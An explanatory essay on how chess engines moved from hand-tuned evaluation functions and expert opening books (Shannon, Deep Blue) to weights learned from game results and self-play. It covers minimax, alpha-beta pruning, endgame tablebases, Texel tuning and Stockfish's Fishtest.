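# What the shift from hand-tuned chess engines to self-play teaches about human knowledge in AI

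## How a chess program chooses a move

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to build a chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves. His design looked ahead through possible moves and judged the resulting positions by rules that people wrote. The strongest engines of the next six decades followed it, including IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, had beaten the champion engine Stockfish after learning to judge positions entirely from games against itself. The strongest engines now all learn to judge positions from games between machines. Chess therefore offers a long and well-measured record of people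 building their knowledge into an AI system and later removing part of it.

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) divides a chess program into three parts: a list of the legal moves, a search that looks ahead, and an evaluation that scores the positions where the search stops. The list of moves follows from the rules, and almost all the difficulty lies in search and evaluation.

### The game tree

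Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules ensure that every game ends. Shannon pointed out that every position is therefore a win that White can force, a win that Black can force, or a draw if both sides play correctly. To find out which, one could draw the game tree. Its root is the present position, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position. The replies branch from there in the same way, until every line ends in checkmate or a draw. (A single move by one side is called a ply.) The rules determine the result at the end of each line, and one can then work back from these results to the root.

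This tree is too large to draw in full. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move and a reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves on each side gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary with the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries.

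So the engine stops after some number of plies and uses an estimate in place of the true result. The evaluation function produces this estimate by scoring a position without looking further ahead. If anyone had an exact evaluation function for chess, the engine could try each legal move once and take the one with the best score. Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, has such a function, and engineers have built a machine that plays it perfectly. Chess has only a rough one, so an engine needs to look ahead to find good moves.

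### Minimax

By convention a positive score favours White and a negative score favours Black. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, that Black has two replies to each, and that the evaluation function gives the four resulting positions these scores:

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −3 | +5 | −3 |

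The +5 is the best of the four for White, but a competent opponent will never allow it. After B, Black chooses the reply that leads to −3. After A, the best Black can do is +1. White should play A, and the position as a whole is worth +1.

This procedure is minimax, and it works at any depth:

- where the search stops, the value of a position is its evaluation score;
- where White is to move, it is the largest value among the positions one move further on;
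- where Black is to move, it is the smallest.

The engine assigns values to positions from the ends of the tree back to the root, then plays the move with the best value. The calculation assumes that Black uses the same scores as White and chooses moves just as carefully, so a trap that only a weak player would fall into adds nothing to a move's value.

### Skipping branches without changing the answer

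If the engine works through the table in order, it can skip the last position. Move A gives White +1. The first reply to B leads to −3, so Black can hold White to −3 or worse after B, which already makes B inferior to A. White would still play A if the last position scored +500 or −500 instead of +5.

Alpha-beta pruning does this throughout the tree. The engine keeps two numbers: alpha, the score White can already secure elsewhere, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to elsewhere. It stops searching a position as soon as it can show that the position's value lies outside the range between them. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2025) defines how accurate the search must be. If the true value lies between alpha and beta, the search must return it exactly. If the true value is alpha or less, the search may return any number from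 the true value up to alpha, and if it is beta or more, any number from beta up to the true value. At the root, alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity, so every possible value lies between them and the final answer is exact. *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified* (Nipkow, 2024) confirms this with a computer-checked proof that alpha-beta and full minimax give the same value.

How much work this saves depends on the order in which the engine takes the moves. Had it begun with B in the example, it would have had to look at all four positions. With the best move first every time, a tree with W moves at each position and a depth of D plies requires only

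W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

positions at the bottom, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. Marsland credits the neatest proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For the small tree above the formula gives three positions out of four. For chess, with about 35 moves per position, a search of six plies shrinks from 1.8 billion positions to 85,749. Programmers therefore go to some trouble over move order, and they use knowledge of chess to do it: many programs try captures first, because the answer to a bad move is often a capture. A poor guess about the order costs time but cannot change the value that the search returns.

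Other shortcuts carry more risk, and some rely on assumptions about chess as well as mathematics. In forward pruning, the engine discards moves that merely look unpromising. Marsland, writing in the mid-1980s, thought most such methods unreliable. Null-move pruning, which Stockfish used in 2016, assumes that making some move is better than passing. That is nearly always true in chess, but it is false in zugzwang, where a player would be safe if the rules allowed a pass. Even storing results for reuse can spoil the guarantee. Wesselink and colleagues built a small tree on which one of Marsland's published versions of alpha-beta with stored results returns a value of 2, although no tree that could justify the answer has that value. They left open whether the algorithm or their criterion is at fault.

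### Shannon's evaluation function

Shannon gave an example of a rule for scoring a position P. With Δ for White's count minus Black's, it comes to this:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

In the formula, K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns a side has. D, S and I are the numbers of its doubled pawns (two on the same file), backward pawns (left behind by their neighbours) and isolated pawns (with no friendly pawn on the files beside them), all of which are weak. M is its mobility, the number of legal moves it has.

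If White has a rook where Black has a knight, and the pieces are otherwise equal, the material score is 5 − 3 = +2. If White also has one doubled pawn and five fewer legal moves than Black, the program subtracts 0.5 for the pawn and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the moves. The total is +1, which means White is ahead by about the value of a pawn.

Chess players learn the piece values of 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 as beginners. The king's value of 200 represents checkmate in the formula, and any number larger than all the other terms combined would work. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates. The dots at the end stand for omitted terms, and an appendix to the paper lists candidates such as passed pawns, rooks on open files, advanced knights, pins and attacks on the squares around the king. Shannon recognised that such principles are generalisations from many games, and that probably any of them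 can be wrong in a particular position.

In 2016, Stockfish still used a function of this kind, which Silver and colleagues write as a list of features, each multiplied by a weight and then added up. This form separates choosing the features from setting their weights. Someone has to decide that doubled pawns matter, and someone or something has to decide that they matter by half a pawn.

### Depth in place of knowledge

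A formula like Shannon's scores a position without considering the moves that are about to follow. If White captures a queen and Black will recapture on the next move, the score between the two captures shows White a queen ahead. Shannon's remedy was to evaluate only quiet positions. Engines do this with a quiescence search, which follows captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because engines still suffer from what Marsland describes as the horizon effect. An engine that is bound to lose a queen puts pawns in the way one after another, which pushes the loss just beyond the depth it searches. In one of Marsland's examples, the engine gives up four pawns this way and still can't save the queen.

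Within its range, though, search can substitute for knowledge. Shannon deliberately left forks, which are attacks on two pieces at once, out of the formula, because an engine that searches a few plies further will reach positions where one of the pieces is gone, and a plain count of material will then register the loss. The evaluation function must still supply knowledge of slower things, such as a weak pawn that will fall in twenty moves' time, well after the search has stopped. A deeper search leaves fewer of these for the evaluation function to cover.

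A chess program that searches one ply deeper than its opponent scores roughly 80 percent of the points, according to several experiments cited by Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*. This figure should not be treated as a general rule. In Othello and checkers, each further ply brings a smaller gain than the one before, and Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, argued that the apparently steady gains in chess were misleading and came from peculiarities of the game and of the programs.

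Each extra ply of search multiplies the work by about 35, or by about six if alpha-beta has the moves in perfect order. Every term in the evaluation function also takes time to compute, which reduces the number of positions the engine can search. Adding correct chess knowledge can therefore make an engine weaker, if using that time to search deeper would have helped more.

People consider far fewer positions than a program that searches every line. Shannon cites an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. Searching every line three moves deep for each side would take about a billion evaluations, and Shannon expected such a program to play badly. He preferred a more selective search that would follow forcing lines further and drop pointless ones early.

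### Measuring strength

Claims that one engine is stronger than another usually come in Elo points, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human players. A difference in rating predicts an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a player rated 2000 against one rated 1800, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.32, and E is 1/1.32, or 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 76 points, for example with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. In the World Chess Federation's conversion table (FIDE, 2023), a score of 80 percent corresponds to a difference of 240 rating points, so the extra ply of search adds about 240 points to a program's rating. After each event, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap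 between the actual and expected scores.

Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, put most grandmasters between 2400 and 2600 but noted that other numbers would have done as well. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, examined games between engines rated from 2901 to 3496, at a time when the highest human rating was 2872. Engine ratings generally come from games against other engines, in a separate pool from human players, so subtracting a human rating from an engine rating gives at best a rough idea of the gap. Berg also found that weaker humans do somewhat better against stronger ones than the Elo formula predicts, while weaker engines do worse. Equally rated engines drew 46 to 84 percent of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. So many draws compress the scale, and a real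 improvement near the top may add only a few points.

### Where people can contribute

Human knowledge can enter an engine, or the play of someone using one, at seven places:

- The rules and the goal. Someone has to specify how the pieces move and that checkmate wins. Silver and colleagues supplied the rules even to AlphaZero.
- The evaluation terms, meaning the features of a position that count at all.
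- The weights on those terms.
- The opening moves. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings for the machine to play from memory, and saw no cheating in it, since masters do the same.
- The design of the search, including which lines to extend and which to drop.
- The training data, if the program learns. People may give it masters' games, or leave it to produce its own.
- Decisions during play, when a person sits beside the engine and can overrule it.

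The sections that follow take these one by one, beginning with the terms and the openings, which engine builders got from strong players.

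## Evaluation terms and opening books supplied by experts

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, is a good example of what experts contributed to an engine, because its builders published the design in detail. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe an evaluation function that, like Shannon's, is a weighted sum of features. It had about 8,000 features, compared with ten in Shannon's sample formula.

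The simplest features were single pieces on particular squares, and the most complex combined pawns, pieces and the positions of both kings. The programmers could set 8,150 numbers, 8,096 in tables and 54 in separate registers. There were more numbers than features because some entries stood for impossible situations, such as a pawn on its own first rank, and others only controlled the calculation. People chose nearly all the features and weights by hand, but the team adjusted a few with automatic tools.

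Extra evaluation terms usually slow an engine's search, but Deep Blue largely avoided this because its 480 chess chips had the evaluation function built into their circuits, and adding terms to the design didn't lengthen the calculation. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position. However, once the chips were made, the team could change the value of a feature but could not add a new one.

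### One table in detail: rooks on files

A rook is usually strongest on a file without pawns, and Shannon's appendix already listed rooks on open files as a candidate term. In Deep Blue this one idea filled two tables, one for each side, with 192 entries apiece. The chip scanned the board one file at a time and recorded five facts for each side:

| Fact about the file | Possible values |
|---|---|
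| Whether an enemy pawn stands on it | 2 |
| What obstructs the rook | 4 |
| Whether the side has a pawn of its own on it | 2 |
| How many of the side's rooks are on it and not behind their own pawns | 3 (none, one or two) |
| How central it is | 4 (a or h, b or g, c or f, d or e) |

Multiplying these gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. If there was an enemy pawn on the file, the obstruction code recorded whether that pawn was unprotected, had a well-guarded bishop or knight in front of it, was protected by a bishop or knight, or was protected by another pawn, which the builders called "granite". If there was no enemy pawn, the code recorded whether the rook could safely reach the last two ranks and, if not, what prevented it.

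Suppose White has castled queenside and has a rook on g1, with no white pawn on the g-file. Black has castled kingside and has a king on h8, a pawn on g7 and a bishop on f8 protecting the pawn. The five facts are then that the file has an enemy pawn, that a bishop or knight protects that pawn, that the file has no white pawn, that it has one white rook, and that it is a b- or g-file. Together they identify a single entry in White's table.

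The entry held ten bits. Six gave a base value, which Deep Blue added directly to the score. The other four held two codes, each for a multiplier of 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5. Deep Blue used one code when the kings had castled on the same side and the other when they had castled on opposite sides. With an invented base value of 12 and multiplier of 1.5, the rook's position would add 12 points to the score. Because the g-file is next to Black's king, another 12 × 1.5 = 18 points would go into a separate calculation of king safety.

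Deep Blue then scaled the king-safety part by the amount of material on the board. This part could keep its full value with most of the pieces present, but shrank almost to zero in an endgame. The same rook on the same file was therefore worth more while there were enough pieces for an attack. The scaling also favored exchanging pieces whenever Deep Blue's king was the less safe of the two, although nobody had written a rule about exchanges.

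Deep Blue gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, since that pawn might soon leave the file. Campbell and colleagues thought this refinement was critical in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

### Finding the missing terms

In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu planned to include every evaluation term found in chess books, then add terms for every known weakness of computers. The second group mattered because strong players look for such weaknesses. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, an international master of comparable playing strength. In February 1996 Kasparov was level with an earlier version of Deep Blue after four games, worked out where it was weak, and won the last two.

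Hsu attributed part of the trouble to engines optimising exactly what their programmers specify, which sometimes leads to moves that no human would consider. Correcting these moves required knowledge that chess books leave out, presumably because human readers don't need it.

Much of this knowledge came from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Before the 1996 match, Benjamin had beaten a smaller version of Deep Blue 2–0, which helped persuade the team to take him on as a consultant. Over the following year the team studied Benjamin's test games and Kasparov's wins, looked for positions that the machine had misjudged, and designed features to cover them. The number of features rose from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Hsu did not need to play chess well to design them. He only needed to know that a feature mattered, because the team could set its weight later in software. They changed weights between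 games of the 1997 match.

Deep Thought 2, Deep Blue's predecessor, had no term in its hardware for detecting bishops of opposite colours, an ending in which each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. Neither bishop can challenge the other, so a side that is a pawn or two ahead often can't win, but the machine would have scored such positions as clearly better for that side. The team corrected the score with a software patch, which slowed the system and caused numerous errors where the software search handed over to the hardware. They kept the patch because the machine played worse without this knowledge.

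Campbell and colleagues do not report a match between Deep Blue and a copy with fewer features, which would have helped show how much these evaluation terms added. After 1996 they spent most of their time on evaluation and left the parallel search almost untouched, but they also more than doubled the number of chips, so the better result in 1997 can't be credited to evaluation alone. Some early test games provide better evidence. Because of a hardware fault, a single chip was running at 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. It still won all ten games against two leading commercial programs. Speed cannot explain that result, but the chip's search also differed from its opponents', and Hsu warned that the commercial programs had positional weaknesses that the chip repeatedly exploited.

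### The opening book and the extended book

Deep Blue played the first moves of a game from an opening book that Benjamin prepared by hand with three other grandmasters, Nick De Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas. The book contained about 4,000 positions, and Deep Blue checked every one in overnight runs. The grandmasters chose openings that led to positions the machine played well, usually ones with complicated tactics. Before each game the team selected a repertoire based on the state of the match, and a small "override" book allowed last-minute changes. The preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov was useless in 1997 because none of those lines occurred.

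The team could keep the opening book as small as 4,000 positions because they had a second source. The extended book, introduced in Deep Thought 2 in 1991, summarised a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. For each move that grandmasters had played in a position, a formula calculated a bonus or penalty, which the search took into account. Suppose the search scores a king's pawn opening at 30 points, where 100 points equal a pawn, and a queen's pawn opening at 24. If the queen's pawn opening has a bonus of 10, its score rises to 34 and Deep Blue plays it. If the search had scored it at 15, the bonus would have raised it only to 25, and Deep Blue would have played the king's pawn opening.

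Deep Blue's formula gave an opening move a bonus if grandmasters had played it often, and especially if they had played it much more often than the alternatives. The bonus also depended on how strong those players were, how their games ended, and how recent the games were. Recency could outweigh some of the other factors, because a player choosing a line today knows the earlier games in it. An annotator's exclamation mark after a move raised its bonus, and a question mark lowered it. Moves that annotators had only suggested counted for less than moves that someone had played. The builders combined these factors in what they called an ad hoc function. The bonus could reach half a pawn, and when one move stood far above the rest, Deep Blue could play it without searching.

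In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the grandmasters' book and the next eight directly from the extended book. It chose moves 18 and 19 by searching, with bonuses of 17 and 9 points for the moves it played. Kasparov then played a new move that was not in the database. In the second game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its ordinary opening book, and the extended book alone kept it within known theory until move 13.

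Benjamin and the other grandmasters decided in advance what the machine should play for one book. For the other, the builders supplied only the formula for weighing moves that the players in the database had chosen in their own games. Despite the bonus, the search could still find and play a much stronger move that grandmasters had overlooked.

### What became of opening books

An opening book can also hide how weak an engine is. In *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* (1994), Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and strong chess player at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled testing his program J. Biit against MacHack VI, then the best engine, around 1969. MacHack always played the same game under the same settings. Berliner chose openings that suited J. Biit, and when it blundered, he extended its book past the blunder. J. Biit won 1½ to ½. Berliner considered the result a joke, because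 it measured his preparation against one predictable opponent.

Organisers of engine tournaments now often choose the openings instead of leaving the choice to the programmers. They do this in the Top Chess Engine Championship, so neither engine can gain from a private book. The two engines play each opening twice, switching colours, so both get a turn with whichever side the opening favours.

The other reason for imposing openings is to avoid draws, which were already frequent between the equally rated engines in Berg's data. The strongest engines would now draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position. Organisers therefore look for openings that leave one side close to losing but still able to draw. An engine that wins from the better side and draws from the worse side has outplayed its opponent. Human opening theory is still useful, but organisers now use it to find lines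 that will get an engine into trouble, whereas in 1997 grandmasters used it to find lines that would suit Deep Blue.

Where the rules allow a private opening book, it still saves time on the clock and lets an engine play moves that someone analysed for hours beforehand. It can also vary the engine's play, so that an opponent can't prepare for a single line as Berliner did. An opening book is less important as a source of good moves. AlphaZero played without one and found many familiar openings by itself, and a top engine that leaves its book early is unlikely to lose for that reason alone.

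### Programs that knew more and searched less

Deep Blue's experts supplied thousands of small judgments, and the program relied on search for everything else. Other researchers hoped to capture more of a master's reasoning, so that a program would need to examine only a few positions. The most famous of them was Mikhail Botvinnik, who was world champion from 1948 to 1963 with two short interruptions. He then worked for decades on a program called PIONEER. According to Reznitsky and Chudakoff, who worked on it, PIONEER grouped pieces into chains, each with paths across the board towards some goal, and searched only moves that helped or hindered these plans.

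Berliner had taken useful ideas from Botvinnik's first book on computer chess, but he found no published game by PIONEER, only solutions to selected positions. Botvinnik had once set 60 test problems for the future program, and just one of them appeared among its results. In 1989 the organisers of the world computer championship offered Botvinnik a machine a hundred times faster than his own and a paid trip to the event, and he declined. Berliner's paper is a polemic by someone with a rival program, but Botvinnik himself admitted in *Computers in chess* (1984) that the chess program was still incomplete after ten years. He blamed the difficulty of the problem, disenchanted mathematicians and a shortage of computer time. The same general method did succeed in scheduling repairs at Russian power stations. The group wrote that program in a few months, and in October 1980 it produced a monthly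 plan in 40 seconds.

*Using Plans in Chess* (Wilkins, 1979) describes PARADISE, a program that got further with chess itself. It held a large body of knowledge as production rules, each of which pairs a pattern with what to do when it appears. The program used these rules to form a plan, then checked the plan by searching only tens of positions. Because it set no limit on depth, it found combinations up to 19 plies long. However, it was limited to middlegame positions in which a sharp tactical blow was available. A program that plays whole games must also handle positions that offer no such blow.

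The fast searchers won in tournaments. At the 1980 world computer championship, the special-purpose machine Belle tied for first place with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that searched selectively. Belle won the playoff convincingly, and *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, but other programmers were reaching the same conclusion. Cray Blitz began as a selective program that used a quick evaluation to discard moves. The time saved was often not worth the risk of discarding a good move, so its programmers gave up the method once they had a faster computer. They kept much of their chess knowledge in the evaluation function, and the program won the 1983 championship.

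Berliner's explanation was the amount of code that chess knowledge would require. He took an ending with bishops and pawns from Botvinnik's published analysis and estimated that a program would need 20 pages of code to evaluate it correctly without search. A search could probably settle it by examining 20 more positions. Thousands of other positions would need similar amounts of special code, and each addition would have to work with all the rest.

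The knowledge would also have to be extremely precise. In another of Botvinnik's examples, from a game Kasparov played in 1989, the program stopped its analysis at a point where Black could win a rook with a check, and it had not considered an important earlier check. Whether such checks work can depend on a single pawn. Berliner noted that White would be lost if the pawn on g3 stood on h3 instead. A search can detect this difference by playing out the check and reaching a position where the rook is gone, but a rule covers it only if its author anticipated the pawn's effect.

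Speed was another obstacle. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), prepared for a discussion at a leading AI conference, notes that no competitive chess program used AI's standard methods of representing knowledge, because those methods were too slow. According to FIDE's *Mikhail Botvinnik*, Botvinnik's approach showed early promise because Soviet computers were limited, and declined once machines were fast enough to search more fully.

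Deep Blue still used some selective search. In three minutes it searched every line to an average depth of about 12 plies, and it followed forcing lines, in which one side has few sensible replies, to as many as 40. The builders gave up about two plies of the full search to make this possible. They used chess knowledge to decide which lines to search further, but the program still searched every move to a minimum depth, so a misjudgment was less likely to make it miss a simple blunder. PIONEER used knowledge to decide which moves to leave out, so a single mistake could ruin its analysis.

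### From endgame advice to exact tables

Donald Michie's group at the University of Edinburgh tried to program expert reasoning for endgames, which are small enough for a computer to check the results exactly. In their system, Advice Language 1 (AL1), each piece of advice consisted of a goal to reach, conditions to preserve on the way, limits on the moves to consider, and a maximum search depth. A table of rules matched the position to a list of advice, ordered from most to least demanding. The program looked for a way to follow the first item against every reply, and if it found none, it tried the next.

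Ivan Bratko used AL1 to defend with king and knight against king and rook. Textbooks tell the defender to keep the king and knight together and stay away from the corners. Bratko turned this into four rules and twelve pieces of advice. He also added a useful principle he had found in no textbook, which was to avoid leaving the king and knight a knight's move apart. Bratko (1979) reported in *Implementing Search Heuristics Using the AL1 Advice-Taking System* that the program performed about as well as a chess master.

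Then came a complete table of the ending. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, a thesis that Michie supervised, describes how to compute one by working backwards, which for White's wins goes as follows:

1. Mark every position in which Black is checkmated as lost for Black.
2. Mark a position with White to move as won if some white move leads to a position that is lost for Black.
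3. Mark a position with Black to move as lost if every black move leads to a position that is won for White.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new positions turn up.

The number of repetitions also gives the length of each win. When a capture leads to a smaller ending, the program can take the result from that ending's table. This is minimax with the true result of the game in place of an estimate, so nobody has to judge which positions are good or bad.

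The table exposed errors in Bratko's program. In one position where the king and knight are already apart, the program plays the natural move, which brings them closer together, and loses. The only move that draws takes the knight further away. The chess master Danny Kopec collected twenty positions that the program got wrong, all with the king and knight apart, and a revised set of rules still contained mistakes. For simpler endings, such as king and pawn against king, Niblett could write a strategy and prove it correct. For rook against knight, the rules became hard to change and understand. AL1 also needed about a minute of computer time for each position, while the table already held the answer.

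The table also corrected human experts. One position with rook against knight goes back, in a slightly different form, to the ninth-century author al-Adli. A chess magazine analysed it wrongly in 1859, the endgame authority Johann Berger made further mistakes, and Reuben Fine relied on Berger's analysis in his 1941 manual. Fine warned against one rook move because he thought it only drew, but the table shows that it wins faster than the line he recommended. Two moves later, he gave an exclamation mark to a move that lengthens the win from 11 moves to 17. That move follows a sensible plan, separating the king from the knight, but the table contains a quicker win that is harder for a person to see. In small trials against the table, masters never won the won positions that take the most moves. A specialist, John Roycroft, later succeeded after studying some of them.

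Deep Blue had endgame tablebases for every position with five or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and for some with six. They hardly mattered against Kasparov, because only one game in 1997 came near a position they covered, and patterns on the chips already covered the drawn endings that might have arisen. The team had checked these patterns against tablebases when designing the chips. By the end of the 2010s, tablebases covered all positions with up to seven pieces, and an engine that reaches one of them can look up the result instead of applying an expert's rule.

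People still have to specify which result the table should record. Niblett's model left out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some forced wins with two bishops against a knight take longer than that, so a table built without the rule lists some positions as won even though the defender can draw them in a tournament. Newer tablebases account for the rule.

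## Using game results to set the weights

Endgame tables made expert judgment unnecessary only in positions with a few pieces. In all other positions, engines still relied on weighted features. Deep Blue's builders set nearly all the weights by hand, although by 1997 a method for having the program set them had existed for almost forty years.

### Samuel's checkers program

The idea of using game results to set the weights came from Arthur Samuel at IBM. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how he gave a program the rules and a list of 38 features, such as control of the centre and the number of squares a side can move to. The program had to work out how much each feature mattered and whether it was good or bad. It used 16 features at a time in its evaluation function and kept the other 22 in reserve.

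The program learned by playing both sides of a game, as "Alpha" and "Beta". Beta's weights stayed fixed during a game, while Alpha adjusted its own after each move. Because looking ahead usually gives a more accurate score than the evaluation function alone, Samuel had Alpha compare its earlier score for a position with the score from a search one move later. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in Alpha's favour probably deserved more weight, and those that had counted against it deserved less. A feature that repeatedly proved the least informative went back to the reserve list, and another took its place. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights.

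Samuel did not let the program adjust the weight of one term, the advantage in pieces. Without some fixed term, Alpha could have made its earlier and later scores agree by giving weight to something useless that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. If Samuel had reversed the sign of the piece term, Alpha would have become steadily better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. He therefore treated this term as part of the instructions that define the task.

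After 28 games, opponents described the program as a better-than-average player. Its learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Samuel steadied it partly by replacing features less often, but found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features. In the sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), the program also learned from recorded expert games but still could not outplay masters. In the unpublished *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel concluded that never telling the program how experts think had been a serious omission.

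### Learning from an expert's choices

Experts can choose a move even when they cannot say what each feature of a position is worth. Tesauro used such choices to train a neural network for backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988). The network was given two positions that the player could have moved to, one of which the expert had chosen, and was trained to pick the better one. Each of its two matching halves reduced one position to a single number, and the difference between the numbers determined the network's choice. As a result, if the network ranked A above B and B above C, it also had to rank A above C. After training, either half could be used as an evaluation function.

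The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro had played both sides. In the largest and hardest group of test positions, the network picked Tesauro's move 65 percent of the time. An earlier network, trained on numerical scores for individual moves, had reached 58 percent. It used 8,000 weights, while the new one used about 300. The complete program won 64 percent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, and about 42 percent against Tesauro.

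The team behind Deep Thought, an ancestor of Deep Blue, tried something similar in chess in 1988. As Nowatzyk (2000) recalls in *DT eval tune*, they used 868 grandmaster games to adjust about 100 parameters so that the program would rank the winner's moves above the alternatives. Some of the fitted values matched well-known chess principles that nobody had put into the evaluation function. But at first the program agreed with grandmasters more often without playing any better. Even after the team improved the method, the best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of fitting, while agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until round 20 or 30. One difficulty was that the three-ply searches used for tuning could not distinguish the many moves that grandmasters choose by calculation from those based on general judgment.

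### Predicting who will win

Chess programmers later set the weights using game results instead of expert moves. The best-known version is the "Texel" method, named after an engine by Peter Österlund, who described it in an online discussion that began in January 2014. According to *Texel's Tuning Method* on the Chessprogramming wiki, the method can tune several hundred parameters at once, and Miguel Ballicora had proposed a similar technique in 2009.

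The programmer collects millions of positions from finished games, typically about 8.8 million according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Each position i has a result Rᵢ, which is 1 if White won the game, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if Black won. The engine gives the position a score qᵢ in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, after a quiescence search has played out any pending captures. The aim is to find weights that minimise the average error

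E = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − s(qᵢ))², where s(q) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Kq/400))

and N is the number of positions. The function s turns the engine's score into a predicted result. It is the same curve as in the Elo formula, with the evaluation in place of the rating difference. The constant K sets how quickly an advantage in centipawns turns into an expected win. The programmer chooses the K that gives the smallest error with the existing weights and then leaves it alone. If K could change as well, doubling every weight and halving K would produce exactly the same predictions.

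Suppose K = 1 and the engine scores a position at +100, a pawn ahead for White. The table shows what happens if a change in the weights lowers this to +50:

| Evaluation | Predicted result | Squared error if the game was drawn | Squared error if White won |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | 0.64 | 0.020 | 0.130 |
| +50 | 0.57 | 0.005 | 0.184 |

The lower evaluation cuts the error by about three quarters if the game was drawn, but increases it if White won. One game is therefore weak evidence, but a large collection can show which evaluation is more accurate. If White wins one in seven games from such positions and draws the rest, the average result is 0.57, and +50 is about right.

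The tuning program can't change the score of one position alone, because all the positions share the same weights. Reducing the bonus for a rook on an open file lowers White's score wherever White has such a rook. The program keeps the reduction only if the error over the whole collection falls. It repeats this for all the weights until no small change reduces the error.

Predicting game results better still doesn't guarantee that an engine will play better. Álvaro Begué, whom Österlund quotes in *The texel evaluation function optimization algorithm*, proposed tuning the weights without playing any new games, but he intended to play many afterwards to check that the new weights made the engine stronger.

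Fitting weights to data had already worked well in Othello. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes Logistello, which beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. Buro chose simple patterns of squares, such as edges, corners and diagonals, and a computer fitted about 1.2 million weights to several million positions from the program's games against itself. Replacing an earlier statistical method with this system improved play about as much as searching two plies deeper.

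### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers use games to decide whether a change to the program is an improvement. The change might be a new weight, a new evaluation term or a different search rule. Since 2013 they have used Fishtest, a system that spreads the games over volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains that after a developer submits a change, each volunteer's computer downloads the current and changed versions, plays them against each other and sends back the results.

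Most changes have effects so small that luck can easily hide them. An improvement of two Elo points raises the expected score from 50 to only 50.3 percent, and detecting this reliably can take tens of thousands of games. Fishtest therefore uses a sequential test, which has no fixed number of games. As results arrive, the test compares how likely they would be under two assumptions, for example that the change adds nothing and that it adds five Elo points. It stops when the evidence for one of them is strong enough.

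For example, the guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* describes a test of a change to another engine. The change would pass once the results were about 18 times as likely with a gain of five Elo points as with no gain, and fail once they were about 9.5 times as likely with no gain. It passed after 4,186 games, of which the new version had won 1,197, lost 1,030 and drawn 1,959. That is a score of 52 percent, or a lead of about 14 Elo points. A smaller improvement would have needed more games.

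Fishtest usually retests a change that passes with fast games, this time allowing more time per move. According to the announcement of Stockfish 15 (2022), the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about one in 65. Volunteers' computers had played roughly a billion games in the preceding year, which suggests an average of very roughly 75,000 games per change. By then Stockfish evaluated positions with NNUE, a small neural network, so these figures include changes to the network and the search as well as to individual weights, but they still show how often skilled programmers propose changes that don't help.

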